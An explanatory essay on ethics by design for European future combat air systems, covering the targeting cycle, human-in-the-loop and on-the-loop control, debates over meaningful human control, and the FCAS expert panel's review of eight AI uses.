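# Ethics by design for future combat air systems: turning ethical requirements into system requirements through use cases

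## What a future combat air system is and what ethics by design asks of it

A future combat air system is a force of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that share data over a common network and fight together. Engineers call it a system of systems because a fighter, a drone or a satellite can each work alone, but the force gets much of its power from the links among them. Such designs use artificial intelligence (AI) to fly the drones, merge sensor data and pick out possible targets, which moves part of the work behind a strike from people to software. Ethics by design responds to that shift by having designers derive system requirements from ethical principles during design, instead of waiting to judge the finished product.

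The fullest public attempt at ethics by design was made for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project that France and Germany launched in 2017 and Spain joined in 2019. That year, the aerospace company Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up an expert panel, the FCAS Forum, to discuss the ethics and law of the project's technology. Azzano, Boria and other Airbus engineers then wrote a white paper for the panel. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS* describes the responsible use of AI as "the translation of ethical principles into the technical design domain".

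France and Germany gave up the joint fighter at the centre of the project in June 2026, after months of deadlock over control and specifications (Rinke, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, 2026). The data network, or combat cloud, was to continue under the FCAS name.

Britain has also used the name FCAS for a programme of its own, which shares no aircraft with the Franco-German-Spanish one and produced a fighter concept called Tempest. In December 2022 Britain, Italy and Japan agreed to merge Tempest with a Japanese project to form the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), whose fighter is due in service by 2035.

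### One imagined mission

Suppose that in the early 2040s an enemy command post, small enough to fit on two trucks, is directing missile attacks from the edge of a village protected by strong air defences. A crewed fighter flies towards it with six remote carriers, uncrewed aircraft that travel with or ahead of a fighter. In *Future Combat Air System* (2020), Airbus planned several types, from disposable craft of 200 kilograms, through recoverable ones of under two tons, to "loyal wingmen" of several tons. In this mission two small carriers scout, two more jam the enemy's radars, and the two largest carry weapons. The fighter stays at a safe distance while the carriers enter the dangerous airspace.

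The combat cloud connects them. In Airbus' *Future Combat Air System (FCAS)* (2023), Ignacio Rosell, who worked on the cloud at Airbus, compared it to the Android phone system. Like Android, it has a communications infrastructure, an operating system and applications from different suppliers, but the "phone" may be a fighter, a warship or a soldier on the ground. Over the village, the cloud merges the scouts' radar and camera data with satellite images into a single picture for the pilot and for the headquarters on the ground.

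Every part of this force uses AI. On the carriers, software plans the route and holds the formation. Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS, told Defense News in *How Europe's next-generation combat jet aims to catch the AI wave* (2024) that a pilot would give a carrier a high-level task, which it would perform autonomously within set boundaries. The Munich start-up NeuralAgent was building small models that run on each drone and keep the network running under jamming. In its simulations, they maintained the connection more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for centrally run models. In the cloud, AI fuses the data and recommends actions. In the cockpit, it can fly the jet, making the pilot what Grohs called a "mission operator".

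Grohs added that the models would at first be frozen, meaning that engineers would retrain them on the ground and they would not learn during a mission. This makes testing much easier, because the model in the air is the one the testers examined.

### The targeting cycle

Air forces divide an attack on a target that turns up during a mission into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out what has to happen in each.

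In the find step, a scouting carrier detects two trucks that were not in earlier images, which makes them a potential target. To fix them, the crew points more sensors at the same spot until it has a positive identification and a position precise enough for a weapon. The sensors then track the trucks continuously. If the trucks drive under trees and the track is lost, the crew has to fix them again, and perhaps find them again. In the step called "target", staff choose the effect they want and the weapon for it, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, check the mission's orders and the list of protected sites, and obtain approval. This is often the slowest step. To engage, the force confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator. Finally, the force uses the sensors again to assess whether the strike worked. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting*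 (2021) has the same sequence but adds "exploit", for opportunities that a strike opens up.

Approval is the fourth step. If software did the finding and fixing, it has already sorted through everything on the ground and presented two trucks, labelled, as worth the pilot's attention. A pilot who approves the strike is relying on that label. There may also be little time between steps. The US Air Force notes that when an armed aircraft detects the target itself, find and fix may be nearly simultaneous, and target and engage may follow without a lengthy approval process. A remote carrier with both a camera and a missile is such an aircraft.

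### In, on and out of the loop

Azzano and colleagues define the three usual terms for the human role by who decides and who can intervene. A human in the loop makes the decisions and acts. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, but the system decides and acts. With the human out of the loop, the system decides and acts and nobody can intervene.

The strike on the trucks could be approved in three ways. With the pilot in the loop, the cockpit display shows the trucks, their identification and the estimate of civilian harm, and no weapon leaves the carrier until the pilot approves. With the pilot on the loop, the system approves the strike by itself and starts a countdown of, say, fifteen seconds, during which the pilot can veto it. If the pilot is busy and does nothing, the strike goes ahead, whereas with the pilot in the loop it would not. With the pilot out of the loop,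 the system approves the strike and passes the order to the carrier, and the pilot may not learn of it until the weapon explodes.

People disagree about which of these a fighter cockpit should have. Verney and Vinçotte, in *Human-On-the-Loop* (2021), argued that the faster the fight, the more people will be on the loop, and that most battle-management decisions in a fighter should work that way. They would reserve the out-of-the-loop mode for exceptional, predefined situations such as missile defence, where people can no longer exercise sound judgement in the time available. They saw no evident ethical problem with a veto as long as the AI is trusted and reliable. Both are retired French Air Force officers who advised Airbus on FCAS, so they had a stake in the answer, and their argument depends mostly on the condition that the AI is reliable. A veto protects the villagers only if the pilot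 has time to notice a mistake, yet Verney and Vinçotte recommend it for moments when time is short. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade over whether a veto amounts to meaningful human control, which requires enough human understanding, influence and responsibility over the use of force.

### The rules any design must respect

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits what may result from any of these modes. Three of its rules bear directly on the strike, and NATO's targeting doctrine includes all three. Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, so they may attack the command post but not the school next to it. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require the attacker to do everything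 feasible to avoid or at least reduce civilian harm, for instance by choosing a smaller weapon. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available at the time.

Allies interpret these rules differently. Under the NATO text, an object normally in civilian use is presumed, in case of doubt, not to be contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that applying one could require more certainty than combat allows. Engineers have to decide what recognition software displays when a lorry's status is uncertain, and two air forces on the same cloud might want different defaults.

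In addition to the law, a force must follow rules of engagement, which are orders that set when, where and how it may use weapons in a given mission. These rules may be stricter than the law but never more permissive. For example, a commander could forbid every strike within 500 metres of the village, even where the law would allow one. Because the rules change from mission to mission, Azzano and colleagues wanted people to be able to adjust the system's operating limits in space and time to fit them.

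A separate rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, applies to the weapon itself. When a state that is party to the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or a new way of fighting, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), counts this among the few rules of humanitarian law that also apply in peacetime. The article does not prescribe how to carry out the review, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends doing it as early as possible, and always before use. Because the duty falls on the state and not on the manufacturer, a company can spend years on a design before a government lawyer objects to it, unless somebody brings the legal questions into the design work.

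How to do that is far from settled. In May 2026, the ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) still described the practical meaning of "lawful by design" as an open question.

### From a principle to a requirement

Engineers build a system to meet requirements, each of which states what the system must do, or a property it must have, under stated conditions. A requirement should be specific enough that two engineers read it the same way. A tester must be able to verify it, which means some possible test result would count as failure. It should also be traceable to the law, order or principle it serves.

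"Humans must stay in control" meets none of these conditions except perhaps the last. In its 2023 article, Airbus said that the combat cloud would recommend actions for a human to validate, but that at high tempo the human would only decide whether to veto them. In the same passage, it promised "full control of a responsible human operator at all times and in all circumstances". That phrase therefore covered both a human in the loop and a human on the loop, so no test could have shown that Airbus had broken its promise by building one instead of the other.

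Compare a requirement for the strike on the trucks, with figures invented for illustration:

> The remote carrier shall not release a weapon at a ground target until the responsible operator has confirmed that target. At the moment of confirmation, the display shall show a sensor image no more than ten seconds old and the current estimate of civilian harm. If the data link fails before the confirmation arrives, the carrier shall withhold the weapon.

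A test team can run this in a simulator several hundred times, cutting the link at random moments and feeding the display old images. A single release without a valid confirmation is a failure. If somebody later proposes raising the limit from ten seconds to sixty to save bandwidth, traceability lets the engineer look up that the limit serves the duty of precaution and ask a lawyer before changing it. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* shows one way to record such links, by putting short reference codes in the text of a use case. For example, a sentence on the operator's need for a clear view of the system's status ends with "HF-08:R".

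Even a good requirement captures only part of the principle. A pilot who presses "confirm" half a second after every prompt would satisfy the requirement above but exercise very little control. The designers could also limit how many proposals reach one pilot at once, or test in the simulator whether pilots catch wrong identifications planted by the testers. Each addition closes a gap, but nobody can prove from the requirements alone that none remain.

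### Why it takes a use case

The figure of ten seconds has to come from the situation, because the principle doesn't specify a time. It depends on how fast the trucks can drive off, how quickly a child can walk into the yard, and how many other carriers the pilot is supervising. A use case supplies this information. It describes a task with its actors, setting and steps, preferably including the steps that go wrong. At each step, the designers ask what the person needs to know and be able to do. The answers become requirements, and the description later serves as the test script.

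A principle such as human control can then lead to different requirements in different use cases. The pilot may have twenty minutes to deal with the command post, so it is reasonable to require confirmation of each target. When a missile will hit the fighter in a few seconds, there is no time for confirmation, and human control may have to mean deciding beforehand where and for how long the automatic defence is active. The method's weakness is that it covers only the situations somebody thought to describe, so a system that behaves well over this village may still do badly over a harbour full of fishing boats.

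### Early choices in a long programme

An Airbus timeline for FCAS ran from a joint concept study in March 2019, through flight demonstrations in 2028 and 2029, to entry into service in 2040. GCAP's industrial partners expect their aircraft to serve beyond 2070. Over such a span, early choices fix the sensors, antennas, computing power and interfaces between different companies' parts, and a later change to any of these affects the rest. If the data link is too narrow to carry a fresh image to the cockpit, no software can meet the ten-second requirement. Procurement also sets a deadline, because it is the phase in which states specify the requirements for human-machine interaction and conduct legal reviews, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026).

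Robert van Tilborg, Airbus's head of business development for future air power, said in *The brain behind the mission* (2026) that separating software from hardware allows capabilities to be upgraded in months, weeks or even days instead of decades. If so, designers could correct many early mistakes quickly, but an update can also remove a safeguard. Analysts told Defense News that a simple software switch might be enough to let a weapon system kill autonomously, and that the incentives to flip it would be strong. Grohs could not rule out that FCAS would be able to change modes in this way, depending on a conflict's rules of engagement. Designers who want the system to keep requiring the pilot's confirmation therefore also need a requirement that specifies whether such a switch may exist, who may use it, and what record its use must leave.

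## Human control: from diplomatic demand to design property, 2013–2022

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapon reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about weapons. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to a minister's promise to the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. In a 2011 doctrine note, however, the Ministry of Defence had described how a drone could search an area for a type of target and report what it found to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if the software properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law.

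Article 36 objected that somebody always sets some parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, so even that drone is under human control in a thin sense. The group used the word "meaningful" to exclude this sense. It asked for adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular object as a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. It also required that a person start the attack with a positive action, and that the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack be accountable for the outcome. These requirements applied to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but a person who launches a weapon that makes several attacks, each needing its own assessment, no longer has meaningful control.

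In the strike on the two trucks, the veto that Verney and Vinçotte recommended does not meet these requirements, because a pilot who lets a fifteen-second countdown run out has taken no positive action. The term "human control" had left that question open. A pilot who confirms the target does take positive action but may still lack the required information. The group wrote in a later briefing that control must be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction (Article 36, 2015).

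Article 36 also disputed the ministry's view of the law. The ministry treated proportionality as a problem that a machine might solve, probably within 15 years. The group argued that nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive, so each case requires a moral judgement. It also argued that the law has force because people who could break it choose to comply.

In a 2015 primer for the Washington think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre extended the demand for human control to engineers. They wanted operators to make informed, conscious decisions, developers to design and test the weapon for effective control, and armed forces to train operators to exercise that control.

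### Eleven principles without the phrase

Diplomats took up the idea in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A group of governmental experts has met there formally since 2017. Participants often dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that the shorter phrase could mean control over the weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. The difference matters to a designer because a pilot who can recall a remote carrier at any time has some control over the weapon system, but may have no say in which truck it hits.

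The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) includes the eleven guiding principles that the treaty's member states endorsed that November, but it does not use the phrase "meaningful human control." The expert group adopts its reports by consensus, so a single state could keep out wording it disliked.

Several principles restate existing duties: humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, states must review new weapons, and accountability runs through a responsible chain of human command. Another suggests considering whether the technology could help states comply with the law. Three concern the talks and any resulting policies: the CCW is an appropriate forum, policies should not hamper peaceful technology, and policymakers should not treat the machines as if they were human.

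The remaining four bear more directly on design. People remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon throughout its life cycle, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Risk assessment should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. Developers should consider the risks of hacking, false data, acquisition by terrorists and proliferation. The interaction between people and machines, which may take different forms at different stages, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with the law.

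According to Article 36 (2019), only the principle on interaction was new that year. It comes closest to a rule on human control, but it could allow both the pilot's confirmation and the countdown with a veto, as long as the strike is lawful. France and Germany presented the eleven principles as a political declaration. They could give an engineer on FCAS a list of subjects to work on, but no threshold to meet.

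The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which comes from its own defence directive. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the Geneva talks, identifies the key issue as whether machines help to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. On this view, manual control has no value in itself. A pilot who drops an unguided bomb has full control until release and none afterwards, whereas a guided weapon may carry out the pilot's intention more reliably.

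The formula also allows weapons that would probably be prohibited under a rule requiring positive action for each attack. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) includes, among the uses of autonomy, selecting and engaging specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. An example would be a carrier ordered to patrol a valley and strike any missile launcher that appears.

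The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* attributes the American position to a practical concern that fixed thresholds could constrain military operations. Other states were still pressing for binding language ahead of a review conference in November 2026. The American term "appropriate" gives testers no more to measure than "meaningful" does, and it lets the armed force that uses the weapon decide what is appropriate.

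### Tracking and tracing

Neither formula specifies what a designer should build. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for conditions that could guide design. They began with how a person in the loop may still control very little. The person may influence one part of the process while the morally important part happens elsewhere, may lack information or options, or may misjudge what the machine can do.

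Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their answer from the debate on free will. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to, because the phobia overrides those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt both conditions to weapon systems, which they treat as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act.

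The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To do so, it must first get the facts right, and for more than one lucky case. The authors use the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which asks what would happen if the facts were different. For a system that reports whether children are present at a target, this gives two tests:

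- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.
- If there were children at the target, the system would report them.

One example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, software that learned from pictures of command posts under camouflage nets might be detecting the nets. It could then classify the two trucks correctly but mistake a farmer's net-covered trailer for a command post.

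Tracking requires both correct facts and system behaviour that changes when people's reasons change. For example, if the commander tightens the rules of engagement during the flight, the carriers have to act differently.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. They may be those of pilots, commanders, designers or legislators, so people can accept the condition and still disagree about whether a given weapon meets it. A weapon can also meet the condition and still be used unlawfully. If a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly culpable.

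The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This need not be the person who presses the button. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the accident, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

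One person must have both kinds of understanding. Programmers may know the software's weaknesses but consider its use the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software for lack of training. In that case nobody meets the condition, even though they intended no misuse.

### A pilot with three seconds

For example, a pilot might approve the strike on the trucks three seconds after the proposal appears. If planners studied the command post for two days, lawyers cleared it, and the pilot memorized the images before take-off, three seconds may be enough to check whether anything near the trucks has changed. But if the software found the trucks only a minute ago, the pilot may be seeing a box, a label and a percentage for the first time.

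Tracking is applied by changing the facts and seeing whether the outcome changes. If a school bus is next to the trucks, the pilot who knows the scene has a fair chance of noticing it. The other pilot might well approve the strike anyway, and then the outcome changes only if the software responds to the bus. If the software reliably detects the bus and blocks the strike, the system as a whole can still meet the tracking condition without the pilot's help.

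Testers could measure this in a simulator by running the approach 200 times, with the bus present in half of the runs, and comparing how often pilots approve the strike. If pilots approve 97% of strikes without the bus and 95% with it, their approval hardly depends on the bus. The test can't determine how large a difference would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that somebody may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, but they don't propose one.

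The tracing condition depends on what people understood beforehand. A pilot who has trained on the software's typical errors, and who knows they will be responsible for a wrong strike, can satisfy it even in three seconds. If the pilot thinks the software's label is practically infallible, someone higher up may satisfy it instead, perhaps a commander who permitted such quick approvals knowing how often the software is wrong. If the commander relied on the manufacturer, and the manufacturer assumed that pilots would check, nobody satisfies it.

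The three-second deadline alone therefore doesn't determine whether either condition is met. It is still a bad sign, because people tend to rely too much on a machine's proposals, and a short deadline leaves them little time to resist that tendency.

### Four properties and what they would mean for an aircraft

A larger Delft team, again including van den Hoven, brought the two conditions closer to engineering in *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which identified four properties that a system of people and AI should have. The paper's examples are automated cars and hiring software, so applying the properties to a combat aircraft takes some extrapolation.

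Carmakers define an "operational design domain", the roads and conditions in which the automation can drive. The Delft team added a moral operating domain, the situations in which a system ought to operate, and wanted the AI to stay within both. For a remote carrier, the technical domain might include attacks on vehicles in any village by daylight, while the moral domain excludes a particular village on market day. Engineers can enforce some such limits with geofencing, or with the kind of software that already stops pilots from flying an aircraft outside its safe limits, but they can't enforce a limit on "excessive harm" this way. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundary to remain blurred, so they leave people to decide when the system should deviate from it.

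People and AI need compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. A car is dangerous if the driver believes the car is in control while its software has assigned control to the driver. In the fighter, the pilot might assume a carrier's camera is pointed at the road into the village when it has turned elsewhere. The display would have to show what each carrier is doing, what it cannot see and which decisions it leaves to the pilot. The software would need a realistic estimate of how many requests a pilot can handle.

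**Ability and authority.** Here the team adopted a rule from research on human-machine systems, which one can write as

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A pilot who has the final say over six carriers but can follow only two video feeds has more authority than control. Designers could limit the number of armed carriers per pilot, space out the requests for decisions, or give some of the decisions to a second operator. Declaring the pilot responsible without making any such change would make things worse.

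Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences, whether in a design office or a cockpit, should be aware of that responsibility at the time. Afterwards, an investigator should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it. For the strike on the trucks, the investigator would need a record of who selected the training images, set the recognition threshold and approved the latest software update, as well as the pilot's confirmation. In a combat cloud with applications from several companies and countries, that record would have to span many organisations.

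Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the situation. The properties are therefore useful headings for working through a use case, but designers still have to work out the numerical values each one requires.

### Control before the cockpit

Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher in Amsterdam, thought that much of this discussion was wrong to focus on the pilot, and used an ordinary F-16 mission to show why in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog. The aircraft has to drop GPS-guided bombs on a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast.

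The find step then consists mostly of navigation. The pilot cannot see the compound from the air, so to fix the target he or she relies on the aircraft's systems and on earlier checks by others. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The bomb's computer suggests when to release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the legality of the strike. This has been routine in crewed aircraft for years, whether or not it counts as a lack of human control.

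*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) traced the earlier targeting decisions, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. In a NATO campaign, the member states' council first approves broad sets of targets. The force commander turns the political guidance into military objectives and tasks. Staff then analyse, vet and validate possible targets, and nominate and rank them for a joint list. Planners match a weapon to each target only after these steps. By one estimate in the article, intelligence personnel do 85 to 90% of targeting work. Software that sorts intelligence can therefore shift control away from people even if it does not control a weapon. It could also increase their control if it helps them understand the situation better.

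The argument is strongest for a fixed target that staff have studied in advance. When two trucks turn up during a mission, there is less time to vet them, and Ekelhof acknowledged elsewhere that the pilot's part in legal compliance may then be very different. The pilot's role still deserves a good deal of attention for such targets.

A related argument is that existing procedures may already be enough. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded that forces may lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they follow steps similar to NATO's and people decide when and how to employ the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that control does not require somebody close to the attack, but doubted that procedures suffice. A commander would have to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could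 tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off in time. Procedures can require these assessments without ensuring that the commander is able to make them.

Scholars have since sorted the means of control into a grid with three layers (institutions, people working with technology, and the technology itself) and three periods. The Dutch armed forces already have something in every cell:

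| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | UN or NATO mission mandate | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| People and technology | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller | After-action report, sent to the public prosecutor |
| Technology | Weapon control status | Feedback loop in some guided weapons | Battle damage assessment |

Autonomous weapons expose two gaps in the middle column. Once a fully autonomous weapon is under way, no operator controls the particular actions it takes to reach its goal, and no independent institution monitors them. Good rules beforehand and a thorough investigation afterwards can make up for some of this, but neither would stop the strike if the school bus arrived after launch.

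### Objections and replies

Many critics find the phrase "meaningful human control" too vague to specify anything. Ekelhof wrote in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), "Nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". As with any principle, designers must break it into parts before a test team can use it. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* divides it into awareness, choice of weapon, control of the context, predictability and accountability. The four Delft properties are another such division. The lists overlap a good deal, but there is no agreement on how much of each part is enough.

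If meaningful control requires a positive human action for each attack, some existing air defences seem not to meet the requirement. Some warships carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew could not approve each shot in time. The American Patriot system, which protects sites on land, can also operate in an automatic mode. Navies and armies have used these weapons for decades, and few people want to ban them. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* adds that requiring a human action gives up one of the main benefits of autonomy, which is removing slow human decisions from the attack.

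Supporters can answer that people control such defensive systems in another way, by limiting how they operate. A British minister told parliament in June 2013 that somebody always sets the parameters of the automatic mode, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Two months earlier, Article 36 had discussed the similar argument that operators understand what triggers the sensor and limit where and for how long it is active. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) treats limits on the weapon's parameters and environment as forms of control, alongside human interaction during use.

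This answer works for a ship at sea with a fast missile approaching and little else in the sky, but much less well over a village, where a sensor can confuse a command truck with a farm lorry. Even the British doctrine note expected early autonomous operation to be feasible only where targets were easy to distinguish and the surroundings uncluttered. The answer also creates a problem for campaigners because it concedes that a positive action for each attack is not always necessary. Armed forces can then gradually widen the permitted area, duration or class of targets, a slippery slope that Article 36 warned about.

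More recent work clarifies the difficulty but does not remove it. The UN expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally defines lethal autonomous weapons by their ability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention, which could describe a defensive gun as well as an attack drone. The ICRC (2026) starts from humanitarian law's requirement for context-specific human assessments. For an automatic defence, the question would then be whether the person who activates it can foresee what it will encounter. On a fighter, that favours short activations against missiles and counts against leaving the same mode on while the aircraft crosses a civilian air route.

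Sceptics also say that a human in the loop may control nothing. Most defenders of meaningful control agree, and conclude that designers must give the person a real ability to intervene. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a chapter on AI in general, says that people must understand how a system reaches decisions in order to control it. It adds that accountability becomes clearer if people can prove that they met reasonable obligations of control at the critical stage.

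Such proof could protect a pilot or incriminate one, depending on what the system records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warned against using people as scapegoats for failures they could not have prevented. A log that contains only the press of the "confirm" button will make the pilot appear responsible. If the log also records what the display showed, for how long, and how many other requests were waiting, an investigator can judge whether the pilot had any real chance of noticing the bus.

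## The FCAS expert panel and its first assessment of eight AI uses, 2019–2021

The FCAS Forum first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria, where 21 people discussed how ethics and law could shape a combat aircraft that had not yet been designed. According to the agenda in the forum's *Topics & Protocols*, Thomas Grohs of Airbus introduced the planned system, and a colonel from the German defence ministry explained what the armed forces needed. A law professor and a theologian spoke after lunch.

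Florian Keisinger, a historian who ran Airbus's campaign for FCAS, and Wolfgang Koch, chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, led the panel. They presented it to the public at an online event on 14 May 2020. Janes (2020) reported that the panel had 17 experts and would last as long as the programme.

The FCAS Forum's *Experts panel* lists people with an unusual mix of backgrounds for an arms project. Anja Dahlmann, a political scientist at a peace research institute, studied the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and Frank Sauer worked on arms control. Ellen Ueberschär and Hartwig von Schubert were theologians, and Nora Bossong was a novelist. Foreign-policy analysts and officials from the defence and foreign ministries also took part. So did the president of Germany's foreign intelligence service, who gave the October 2020 meeting a forecast of threats up to 2040.

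The organisers chose the panel's members. In an interview in SLDinfo's *FCAS Expert Commission on the Responsible Use of Technologies* (2020), Dirk Hoke, then head of Airbus's defence business, said they had first wanted people who could lay the groundwork for FCAS and ultimately make decisions, which meant the defence ministry. They were also determined to include the foreign ministry, and they invited experts from foundations, universities and think tanks. Two Airbus managers, Grohs and the company's head of FCAS, had permanent seats.

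The panel was independent, according to Airbus' *FCAS responsible use of new technologies* (2020), and its members worked without pay and answered only to their conscience. In *Defence and responsibility*, Keisinger and Koch planned two meetings a year and promised to publish the results. The FCAS Forum lists one working meeting in 2020, two in 2021 and one in 2022. The minutes are long and often frank, but they seldom name the speakers in discussions, so a reader usually can't tell whether an objection came from a general or a peace researcher.

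From the start, the organisers wanted to work on engineering. Keisinger and Koch described the two tasks as defining the relevant principles and implementing them through technology. In November 2020, eighteen members signed the FCAS Forum's joint article *Ethics of defence*, which set the goal of giving developers ethical requirements and a process for implementing them. The members wrote that FCAS would be ineffective and therefore pointless without a great deal of automation, so the key question was how an automated decision could remain a human one. This put critics and engineers to work on the same problem, but it also meant that the panel would not discuss whether to automate FCAS.

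Grohs told the launch event that FCAS had few ethical requirements so far and that the panel would draw up the list, according to Defense.info's *Artificial Intelligence, the Future Combat Air System and Shaping a Way Ahead* (2020).

### Eight uses of AI

In October 2020, Grohs told the panel that some of his colleagues had started looking for technical answers on their own initiative. They presented the result, the white paper by Azzano and colleagues, in April 2021. Airbus described all nine authors as engineers, although Keisinger was among them.

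The panel asked how the ethical and legal implications of military AI would affect the technical implementation of FCAS. To make the question manageable, it selected eight uses of AI that it considered representative. The examples in the right-hand column apply each use to the strike on the two trucks.

| Use case | What the AI would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and execution | Plan the mission beforehand and replan it in flight | Reroute the carriers around a newly discovered radar |
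| Target detection, recognition and identification | Find and identify possible targets | Label the two trucks as a command post |
| Situational awareness | Assemble a shared digital picture of the tactical situation | Merge the scouts' images with satellite data |
| Flight guidance, navigation and control | Steer swarms of aircraft, partly with machine learning | Keep six carriers in formation |
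| Threat assessment and aiming analysis | Analyse threats and aim weapons with neural networks | Work out which missile battery can reach the fighter |
| Cyber security and resilience | Detect anomalies and hostile activity in networks | Notice false messages on the data link |
| Operator training | Help to train the system's operators | Generate practice missions |
| Reduced life cycle cost | Analyse data from production, maintenance and logistics | Predict when an engine part will fail |

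Most of the white paper's eight "use cases" are closer to fields of application. The paper describes each in a sentence or two, without specifying who is involved, where it happens or what goes wrong.

Azzano and colleagues called three of the eight uses relatively uncritical ethically: cyber security, operator training and life-cycle cost. Some of the others might become critical if people used them improperly or if the design did not confine them with enough human control. But they rejected a strict division into critical and uncritical uses, because the uses depend on one another in both design and operation. For example, the situational-awareness software's picture may go to a pilot's display or directly to the mission-planning software. If the recognition software mislabels a farm lorry, the error enters that picture, and the planning software may send an armed carrier towards the lorry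 before anyone has looked at it.

The same reasoning casts some doubt on the three uncritical uses. If the cyber-security software mistakes a carrier's messages for an intrusion and blocks them, the pilot loses contact with an armed aircraft. If the recognition software in the training simulator is always right, pilots who train on it will learn to press "confirm" without checking. A designer who skipped the ethical analysis because a use was called "uncritical" would miss both problems.

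Azzano and colleagues concluded that FCAS needs meaningful human control, in the loop or on the loop, at "cardinal design points". They did not say which points these are, or where a veto would be enough. They also thought the sub-functions of the individual uses would almost inevitably become more autonomous, which makes it more urgent to settle where a person has to decide.

### The trial of the questionnaire

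To test one use in more detail, the engineers turned to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire with which developers assess their own systems. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote it between 2018 and 2020. The group had 52 members, one of them from Airbus. Its guidelines of April 2019 start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and derive seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

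- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Most of these are still principles, and the questions are meant to make them more concrete. The initial list had 131 questions, the number the engineers reported to the panel. The expert group published a final list with an online tool in July 2020. The slides for the April 2021 meeting, the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), include examples. Developers should say whether independent third parties can audit the system, whether they continuously survey users on how well they understand its decisions, and whether they have considered setting up an ethics review board.

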